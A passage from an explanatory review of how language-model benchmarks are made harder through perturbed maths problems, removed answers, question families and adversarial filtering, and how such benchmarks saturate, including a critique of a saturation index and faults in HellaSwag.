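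The remaining drops had various causes. Phi-2's disappeared when the model wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models whose drops Długosz and colleagues could not explain without appealing to patterns learned from training data. All of these models are small by current standards, and GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points in the original study.

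### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The results for irrelevant clauses are harder to dismiss, because Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop in performance for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, but on Sunday "five of them were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. In another, a shopper wants to know what to pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated last year's price instead.

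Some of the other clauses are less clear. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't change the bill, but a reader could reasonably wonder why anyone would mention it.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote new ones. On all 945 usable questions, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. On those, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

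The post concludes that it was mostly reasonable for the models to treat the extra information as relevant. That is probably true of many questions, but the filter may have removed too much. It rejected a clause saying that the same bags held a different weight last season, which most readers would ignore. A language model did the filtering, so it may have removed the clauses that mislead language models. GPT-4o's score also recovered on the filtered questions, so the recovery is not evidence that newer models have improved. The 117 questions are too few to rule out a remaining drop of several points.

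### Mathematics problems written as programs

Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, had earlier used a similar method on harder problems, rewriting 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in the MATH benchmark as small programs. One original problem is to find the probability that the two Es are not adjacent when someone shuffles the letters of "SIXTEEN". The answer is 5/7. The program generates a new string with two Es and calculates the answer as (length − 2) / length, so a ten-letter string gives 8/10, or 4/5. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

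A problem counted as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. Srivastava and colleagues called the relative loss the reasoning gap. For GPT-4, accuracy fell from 25.98% to 10.82%:

reasoning gap = (25.98 − 10.82) / 25.98 = 58.4%

The other models, which included Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, had gaps of up to 80.3%. Srivastava and colleagues treated a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100 as full memorisation, but unreliable reasoning also produces a gap. A model that has memorised nothing and solves each version of a problem with a probability of 80% will get all four versions right 41% of the time, which is a gap of 49%. However, the measured gaps were nearly as large with one new version as with three. Random errors would have widened the gap with each added version, so most of the failures were probably more systematic.

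The study has other weaknesses, which Srivastava and colleagues partly acknowledged. They didn't use prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, and expected better prompting to reduce the gap. Some new versions were also harder or badly formed. For example, the program that generates new versions of a problem about two spinners can add several numbers to a spinner that the text still describes as having four sections. GPT-4 replied that it had no solution to any of the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that its original answer had been spurious, but the question may have contradicted itself.

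### Removing the right answer

A program can change the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but most exam questions have no numbers to change. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) instead replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. This edit works for almost any multiple-choice question. A model that has memorised the old answer can no longer choose it, and has to reject the other options instead.

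They applied this to 13,346 questions from the public MMLU test and 950 from a private Spanish university entrance exam. These are some of the results on the English version of MMLU:

| Model | Original accuracy | With the right answer replaced | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 17 |
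| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 86 |

The average relative loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on memory, and that the larger loss on the public test was a sign of contamination. But the private questions had never been published, so memorised test questions can explain only a small part of the drop.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score of 9% suggests another cause. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others", which Sánchez Salido and colleagues note is usually wrong in real exams. A model may also know the subject well enough to recognise the best answer but not to be sure that three plausible ones are false. People probably find this harder too, though the researchers left that comparison for later work.

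They also reported larger drops in a test's original language than in translation, which would be another sign of memorisation. But their average drops were slightly smaller in the original language, at 56.9% versus 58.4% in translation on MMLU and 49.8% versus 50.2% on the Spanish exam.

### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

Current models do well on most questions that most people find easy, so the more interesting issue is how often they still fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with families of such questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

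The team at Google drew up a list of 23 basic skills from widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes by AI models, then wrote new seed questions. Five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each answered every question four times, and the team kept a question only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple and needed no expertise, and that a leading model's failure on it would be shocking. This left 321 seed questions.

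For each seed, the team wrote four variants that changed such things as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The correct answer could change too. Every variant also had to produce at least one error, this time from a panel of seven models. The team discarded six seeds for which they could not find four such variants, and then filtered the rest:

| Step | Families left | Questions left |
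|---|---|---|
| Complete families of five | 315 | 1,575 |
| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 | 1,255 |
| Reviewers found no serious fault in the family | 136 | 680 |
| The team removed one variant from each family | 136 | 544 |

The review removed 115 of the 251 families that had passed the human test, because of ambiguous questions, wrong answers in the key, unfaithful variants or problems with automatic grading. That is a high rate, but faulty questions also build up in other datasets whose questions were selected because models got them wrong. Each of the remaining 136 families has a seed question and three variants, and 79 of the families include images. The team published 28 families and kept the other 108 private.

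### Scoring repeated answers

Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to every question from each model. They used two scores with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is right, and pass^k is the probability that all k are right. They took pass^k from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for AI agents. If c of n answers are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

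pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model gets five of its six answers to a question right. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and in 5 of them all four are correct. Pass^4, the chance that all four chosen answers are correct, is therefore 5/15, or 33%. Pass@4, the chance that at least one is correct, is 100%, because only one of the six answers is wrong.

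Family pass^4 multiplies the pass^4 scores of a family's four questions, which gives the probability that all sixteen answers are right. If the model in the example always gets the other three questions right, its score is:

family pass^4 = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 33%

Yet 23 of its 24 answers (96%) were correct. Family pass@4 is far more lenient, since it requires only one correct answer among the sixteen given to the four questions.

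### What the models scored

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools. These are the top five and three others, in per cent:

| Model | Single answer | At least one of sixteen right | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 100.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 100.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
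| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% when all sixteen had to be right. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right and its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions.

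GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model. Its average pass@4 on single questions was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so asking the same question again made almost no difference. It apparently missed about eleven of the 544 questions (2%) nearly every time, in about ten of the 136 families (7.6%), and got almost everything else right every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model missed in all six attempts, and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

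Kelly and colleagues concluded that a lack of underlying ability rarely explains leading models' failures, since the models solved almost every family at least once. This is weak evidence, because a model can miss one question all six times and still score 100% on family pass@4 by solving a different question in the family. It may have the general skill but be unable to handle that particular image or wording.

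The pattern of failures within families supports this more specific reading. A model that could not count objects would tend to miss several questions in a counting family, but missing one question only weakly predicted missing another. If failures on the four questions were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 of 93.8% on single questions would give a family score of 77.4%. Its actual score was 80.5%.

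Different models often missed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The 18 models got 78 of 108 answers to it wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Reviewers had judged this family clear and its answers correct, but the outside raters had tried only the seed questions, so there is no direct measure of how hard people would find that variant.

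### Images and extra reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 8% of cases, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model agreed in 84% of cases.

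More reasoning helped mainly with text. This table shows how often Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen answers right, in per cent:

| Kind of question | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1 | 97.5 |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1 | 83.7 |
| Space and position | 67.9 | 73.1 |
| Vision | 66.8 | 69.9 |
| All questions | 63.1 | 80.5 |

A model that reasons for longer can recheck a calculation or recount letters, but this helps less if it misread the picture. The benefit also varied between models. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18.1 points overall, while Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% at its highest effort and 86.8% at low effort.

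### Would people get all sixteen right?

People took about a minute on a typical seed and got 90.8% of the final seeds right, which is lower than the single-answer accuracy of the best twelve models. The team kept only seeds that at least three of four raters had solved, which inflates the human figure and guarantees that it is at least 75%. On all 315 candidate seeds, human accuracy was 80.3%.

The comparison is rough because each person answered a question once, with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and nobody answered the variants. If people had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right and made independent errors, they would get all four questions in a family right 68% of the time and all sixteen answers right 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better than 21%, because someone who understands a question will usually answer it the same way again. But the results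 are evidence against Mirzadeh and colleagues' assumption that people almost never slip on easy problems, since a reviewer blamed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers on the raters rather than the questions.

People and models also differed in which kinds of question were hardest. Across the candidate seeds, people scored lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and highest on vision (84%), while the 18 models scored highest on mathematics (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). How easy a question is for most people can therefore be a poor guide to how easy it is for a model.

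The results also don't show how often current models fail on ordinary easy questions, because at least one panel model had to get a seed or variant wrong for it to be included. This filter was fairly mild, since one error among twenty or more answers was enough. Sixteen of the 18 tested models also came out after the team had finished collecting questions, but most are successors of panel models and may have inherited some of their weaknesses.

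Requiring every answer to be right makes sense for software that runs the same kind of task many times without supervision. It is less suitable for comparing models with people unless people face the same requirement. As with contrast sets, the score depends on how many answers have to be right. A missing answer also fails the whole family, whatever the reason it is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time. Its family score was 63.0%, and would have been 67.4% if Kelly and colleagues had counted refusals and other missing answers as correct.

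## Whether harder variants keep a benchmark from saturating

People who build a test from a model's mistakes hope it will stay difficult longer than the test it replaces. The adversarial datasets released between 2019 and 2021 are now old enough to show whether they did.

### How long the harder sets lasted

The table gives scores in per cent. Unlike fine-tuned models, prompted ones get only instructions and perhaps a few worked examples.

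| Dataset | Released | Best score at release | Human score | Latest score found | Time to reach human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 47.3 (BERT, fine-tuned) | 95.6 | 95.4 (Claude 3 Opus, 2024, prompted) | About four years |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 79.1 (RoBERTa, fine-tuned) | 94.0 | 91.2 (by 2022, fine-tuned); 87.5 (GPT-4, 2023, prompted) | Not reached by these scores |
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 2019 | 73.8, 50.7 and 48.3 (RoBERTa, then XLNet, fine-tuned) | Not found | Not found | Unknown |
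| AdvGLUE | 2021 | 60.9 (DeBERTa, fine-tuned) | 85 to 92, depending on the task | 76.8 (DeepSeek Chat, 2025, prompted) | Not reached by this score |

HellaSwag, by Zellers and colleagues, has the clearest history. The LLM Stats leaderboard lists Claude 3 Opus at 95.4%, GPT-4 at 95.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 93.3%. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored too close to the human 95.6% to tell the two apart on about 10,000 questions. HellaSwag therefore lasted about four years, compared with twenty months for SuperGLUE and a few months for SWAG. SWAG was also adversarially filtered, so filtering alone does not explain why HellaSwag lasted longer than SWAG. HellaSwag also used a stronger adversary and a better generator of wrong endings.

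A large gap between model and human accuracy at release did not guarantee that a benchmark would take long to saturate. Models started 48 points below human accuracy on HellaSwag and only 15 points below on WinoGrande, yet the WinoGrande scores in the table are still below human accuracy. But those scores are several years old, and stronger models have probably closed the rest of the gap.

The AdvGLUE figures are less comparable. The 2021 score comes from the private test set and the 2025 score from the much smaller public one. The human scores come from the same annotators whose agreement decided which questions to keep. For the other three datasets, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses developers' self-reported scores, which may come from different prompts.

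### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

Once the best models reach 95%, the remaining errors may say more about the questions than about the models. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for faults in all 10,042 questions of HellaSwag's public validation set, which most developers use as the test. Two people also checked 100 of the questions. The last column shows how often those two agreed with each other:

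| Fault | Questions with the fault, according to Gemini (%) | Agreement between the two people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typo or bad grammar in the question | 30.9 | 78 |
| Typo or bad grammar in the correct ending | 24.1 | 86 |
| Typo or bad grammar in a wrong ending | 68.6 | 73 |
| A wrong ending that is nonsense in itself | 85.1 | 40 |
| More than one equally good ending | 8.0 | 7 |
| Intended ending makes no sense in context | 3.2 | 88 |
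| A different ending is the best one | 1.1 | 86 |

The grammar figures are fairly reliable, but the 85.1% figure is not, because the two people agreed on fewer than half of the questions. The 88% agreement on senseless endings is also weak support, since such endings are rare and both people usually answered "no". Earlier, in 2023, Edwin Chen estimated that 36% of a sample of 300 questions contained errors.

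Most of these faults do not make the marked answer wrong. Bad grammar in a wrong ending makes a question easier, because a model can reject the ending by its grammar alone. Only the last three faults in the table limit the highest possible score.

By a rough calculation, label error could account for all of the remaining 4.6% that the best models get wrong. Suppose a perfect reader misses the 1.1% of questions on which a different ending is best, and gets half of another 8.0% wrong because they require a guess between two good endings. That reader would score about 94.9%, no higher than GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus.

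But this calculation depends mostly on the 8.0%, which is the least reliable number in the audit. The two people almost never named the same alternative endings, and Chizhov and colleagues left this category out of their later analysis. Gemini was also told which ending was labelled correct, so it may have missed some wrong labels.

Label errors explain a smaller share of weaker models' mistakes. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, scored 92% overall and 67% on questions whose intended ending made no sense. Those questions were 3.2% of the total, so they account for about one of the model's eight percentage points of error (3.2% × 33%).

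### Answering HellaSwag without the question

The bigger problem is what a correct answer shows. Chizhov and colleagues removed the context from every question and left only the four endings. They scored models in two ways. In one, a program chose the ending to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. In the other, the model saw all four endings and named one. These are some of the results, in per cent:

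| Model and method | With the question | Endings only | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, probability | 62 | 47 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 32B, probability | 87 | 65 | 74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, probability | 84 | 62 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, naming an ending | 92 | 70 | 70 |
| OLMo 2 32B, naming an ending | 86 | 50 | 50 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Ten models kept about 68% of their choices when the question was removed, and all ten still answered the same 18% of questions correctly. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, which memorised answers would not explain.

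Newer models can often recognise machine-written endings that BERT did not, which probably explains much of this. The law questions that Ovcharov filtered with Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same weakness.

Still, an unchanged choice does not prove that a model ignored the question. Qwen missed about 30% of the questions from the endings alone, and it recovered roughly 25 of those 30 points once it could read the context, which is 83% accuracy on the questions it could not answer by elimination. The model was clearly using the context, but HellaSwag's overall score mixes this skill with an ability to spot bad writing.

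Chizhov and colleagues ran similar checks on WinoGrande. Without the sentence, Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. This is a weak test, because the options are single words and contain almost no clues by themselves. RoBERTa scored 50.0% when it saw only part of each sentence, which is better evidence that the filter worked.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. But Chizhov and colleagues say that filtering out the faulty questions would remove most of the questions based on video captions and leave a narrow test about how-to articles.

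### A saturation index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and colleagues looked for design choices that make benchmarks last. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, were text-only, and had clear documentation, clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard. The team also added benchmarks from highly cited papers and from searches for underrepresented types, which brought the total to 60. The 60 include HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ANLI, but not AdvGLUE.

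The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the expected random error in that gap. If s₁ and s₅ are their scores as proportions and n is the number of questions, then:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models' scores are too close to distinguish. The team calls an index of 0.7 or more high and one of 0.9 or more very high.

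On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top score was 99.2% and the fifth was 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the calculation is:

SE = √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4] = 0.034

R = 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30

saturation index = e^(−0.30²) = 0.92

This result depends heavily on dividing by √n, whereas the usual formula for random error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to keep the number of questions from dominating the index, but it gives 500 questions the weight of about 22. With n instead, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which counts as low.

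The index also doesn't measure how close a test is to its ceiling. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, scored 0.99 on the index although the best models got only about 79% right. The team calls this stagnation, meaning that the leading models score about the same but still have room to improve.

HellaSwag has the opposite problem. Its index is only moderate, at 0.66, even though the best models already perform at the human level and many of the remaining questions may have no single right answer. The index is based on the top three scores on LLM Stats. Adding the fourth and fifth models could not raise it, but a different leaderboard could give a different value.

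### What the 2026 study found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index. Akhtar and colleagues had expected six features to slow saturation:

| Feature expected to help | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test answers | 8 hidden, 52 public | No meaningful difference |
| Several languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Less saturated, but also younger |
| Human authors instead of synthetic data | Several categories | Not supported; synthetic sets are less saturated so far, but recent |
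| Open-ended answers | 31 open, 28 closed | No meaningful difference |
| Being newer and less widely used | All 60 | A weak trend with age; none with citations after adjusting for age |
| No templates | 46 without, 14 with | No significant difference |

Three of these bear directly on the methods that researchers tried after GLUE. AdvGLUE has a hidden test set, and Google kept most of Humanity's First Exam private. The study found no sign that secrecy slows saturation, but it covered few hidden benchmarks (only four, by one count in the paper). Secrecy can still keep models from memorising the answers.

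Benchmarks built from templates did not saturate significantly faster, which is mildly encouraging for CheckList and GSM-Symbolic. But the study included only 14 such benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Who writes the examples matters most for contrast sets, which rely on experts. According to the paper's abstract, benchmarks made by experts resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but the results are more tentative. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and although expert ones seemed less saturated at similar ages, the team still treated age as a possible explanation for the difference.

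Even age had little effect. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had lower indices, but the formula makes this likely. If MATH-500 had 10,000 questions instead of 500 and the scores stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.68.

The study did not compare adversarial datasets with ordinary ones, so its suggestion that adversarial design may delay saturation remains untested. It also recommends updating benchmarks regularly, but two of its examples show that updates don't always prevent saturation. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99, and LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming problems, had 0.77.

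### Applying the index to writing

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, July 2026) used the index to compare code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing. Only the seven writing benchmarks were new. The rest came from the earlier study's data, so the results are not an independent check of that study's findings.

Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of the top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that writing tasks have a lower ceiling because the best answer partly depends on the reader's taste. No model, however large, can work out that taste from the prompt.

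That is a reasonable explanation, but the index is weak evidence for it. Akhtar and colleagues designed their error formula for accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and warned that scores given by a judge need a different formula. A small test also tends to get a high index, whatever its subject.

Adversarial datasets can have a lower ceiling because filtering favours questions that people disagree about. If these questions are truly ambiguous, even much better models will level off below 100%.

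### Headroom and meaning

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* describes a cycle in which saturated tests create demand for harder ones, and examines whether passing them shows any reasoning ability. Harder tests can be used to give scores room to rise, so that models spread out again, or to make a high score good evidence of the skill the test is named after. Difficulty achieves the first aim for a time, but the second depends on what the questions require.

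| Dataset | Did it restore headroom? | Did it restore meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Yes, for about four years | Only partly: Qwen 2.5 32B gets 70% without the question |
| WinoGrande | Yes, though only 15 points at release | Largely: RoBERTa could not use part of a sentence, but many questions lost their twins |
| ANLI | Yes: the best scores in rounds 2 and 3 were about 50% | Doubtful: RoBERTa did almost as well there without the passage |
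| AdvGLUE | Yes: DeBERTa fell from 92.7% to 60.9% | Partly: distracting additions are a fair test, but some word changes alter the right answer |

All four methods made room for scores to improve again, but none fully restored the scores' value as a measure of skill. These two aims can conflict because wrong and ambiguous labels also keep scores down. Models will never score 100% on a test with enough of these labels, so the test may look unsolved long after they have learned the skill.

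A saturated test with poor questions is worse still. Akhtar and colleagues warned when presenting the study that such a test creates false confidence that a question about models' abilities is settled. HellaSwag is close to being such a test, since a 95% score could come from common sense, from spotting badly written endings, or from both.

The expert-edited IMDb reviews, by contrast, left little room for improvement, and by 2023 the best classifier did as well as people on them. They no longer separate the best models, but because the edits changed little besides the opinion, a high score on them is better evidence that a model follows the opinion itself.
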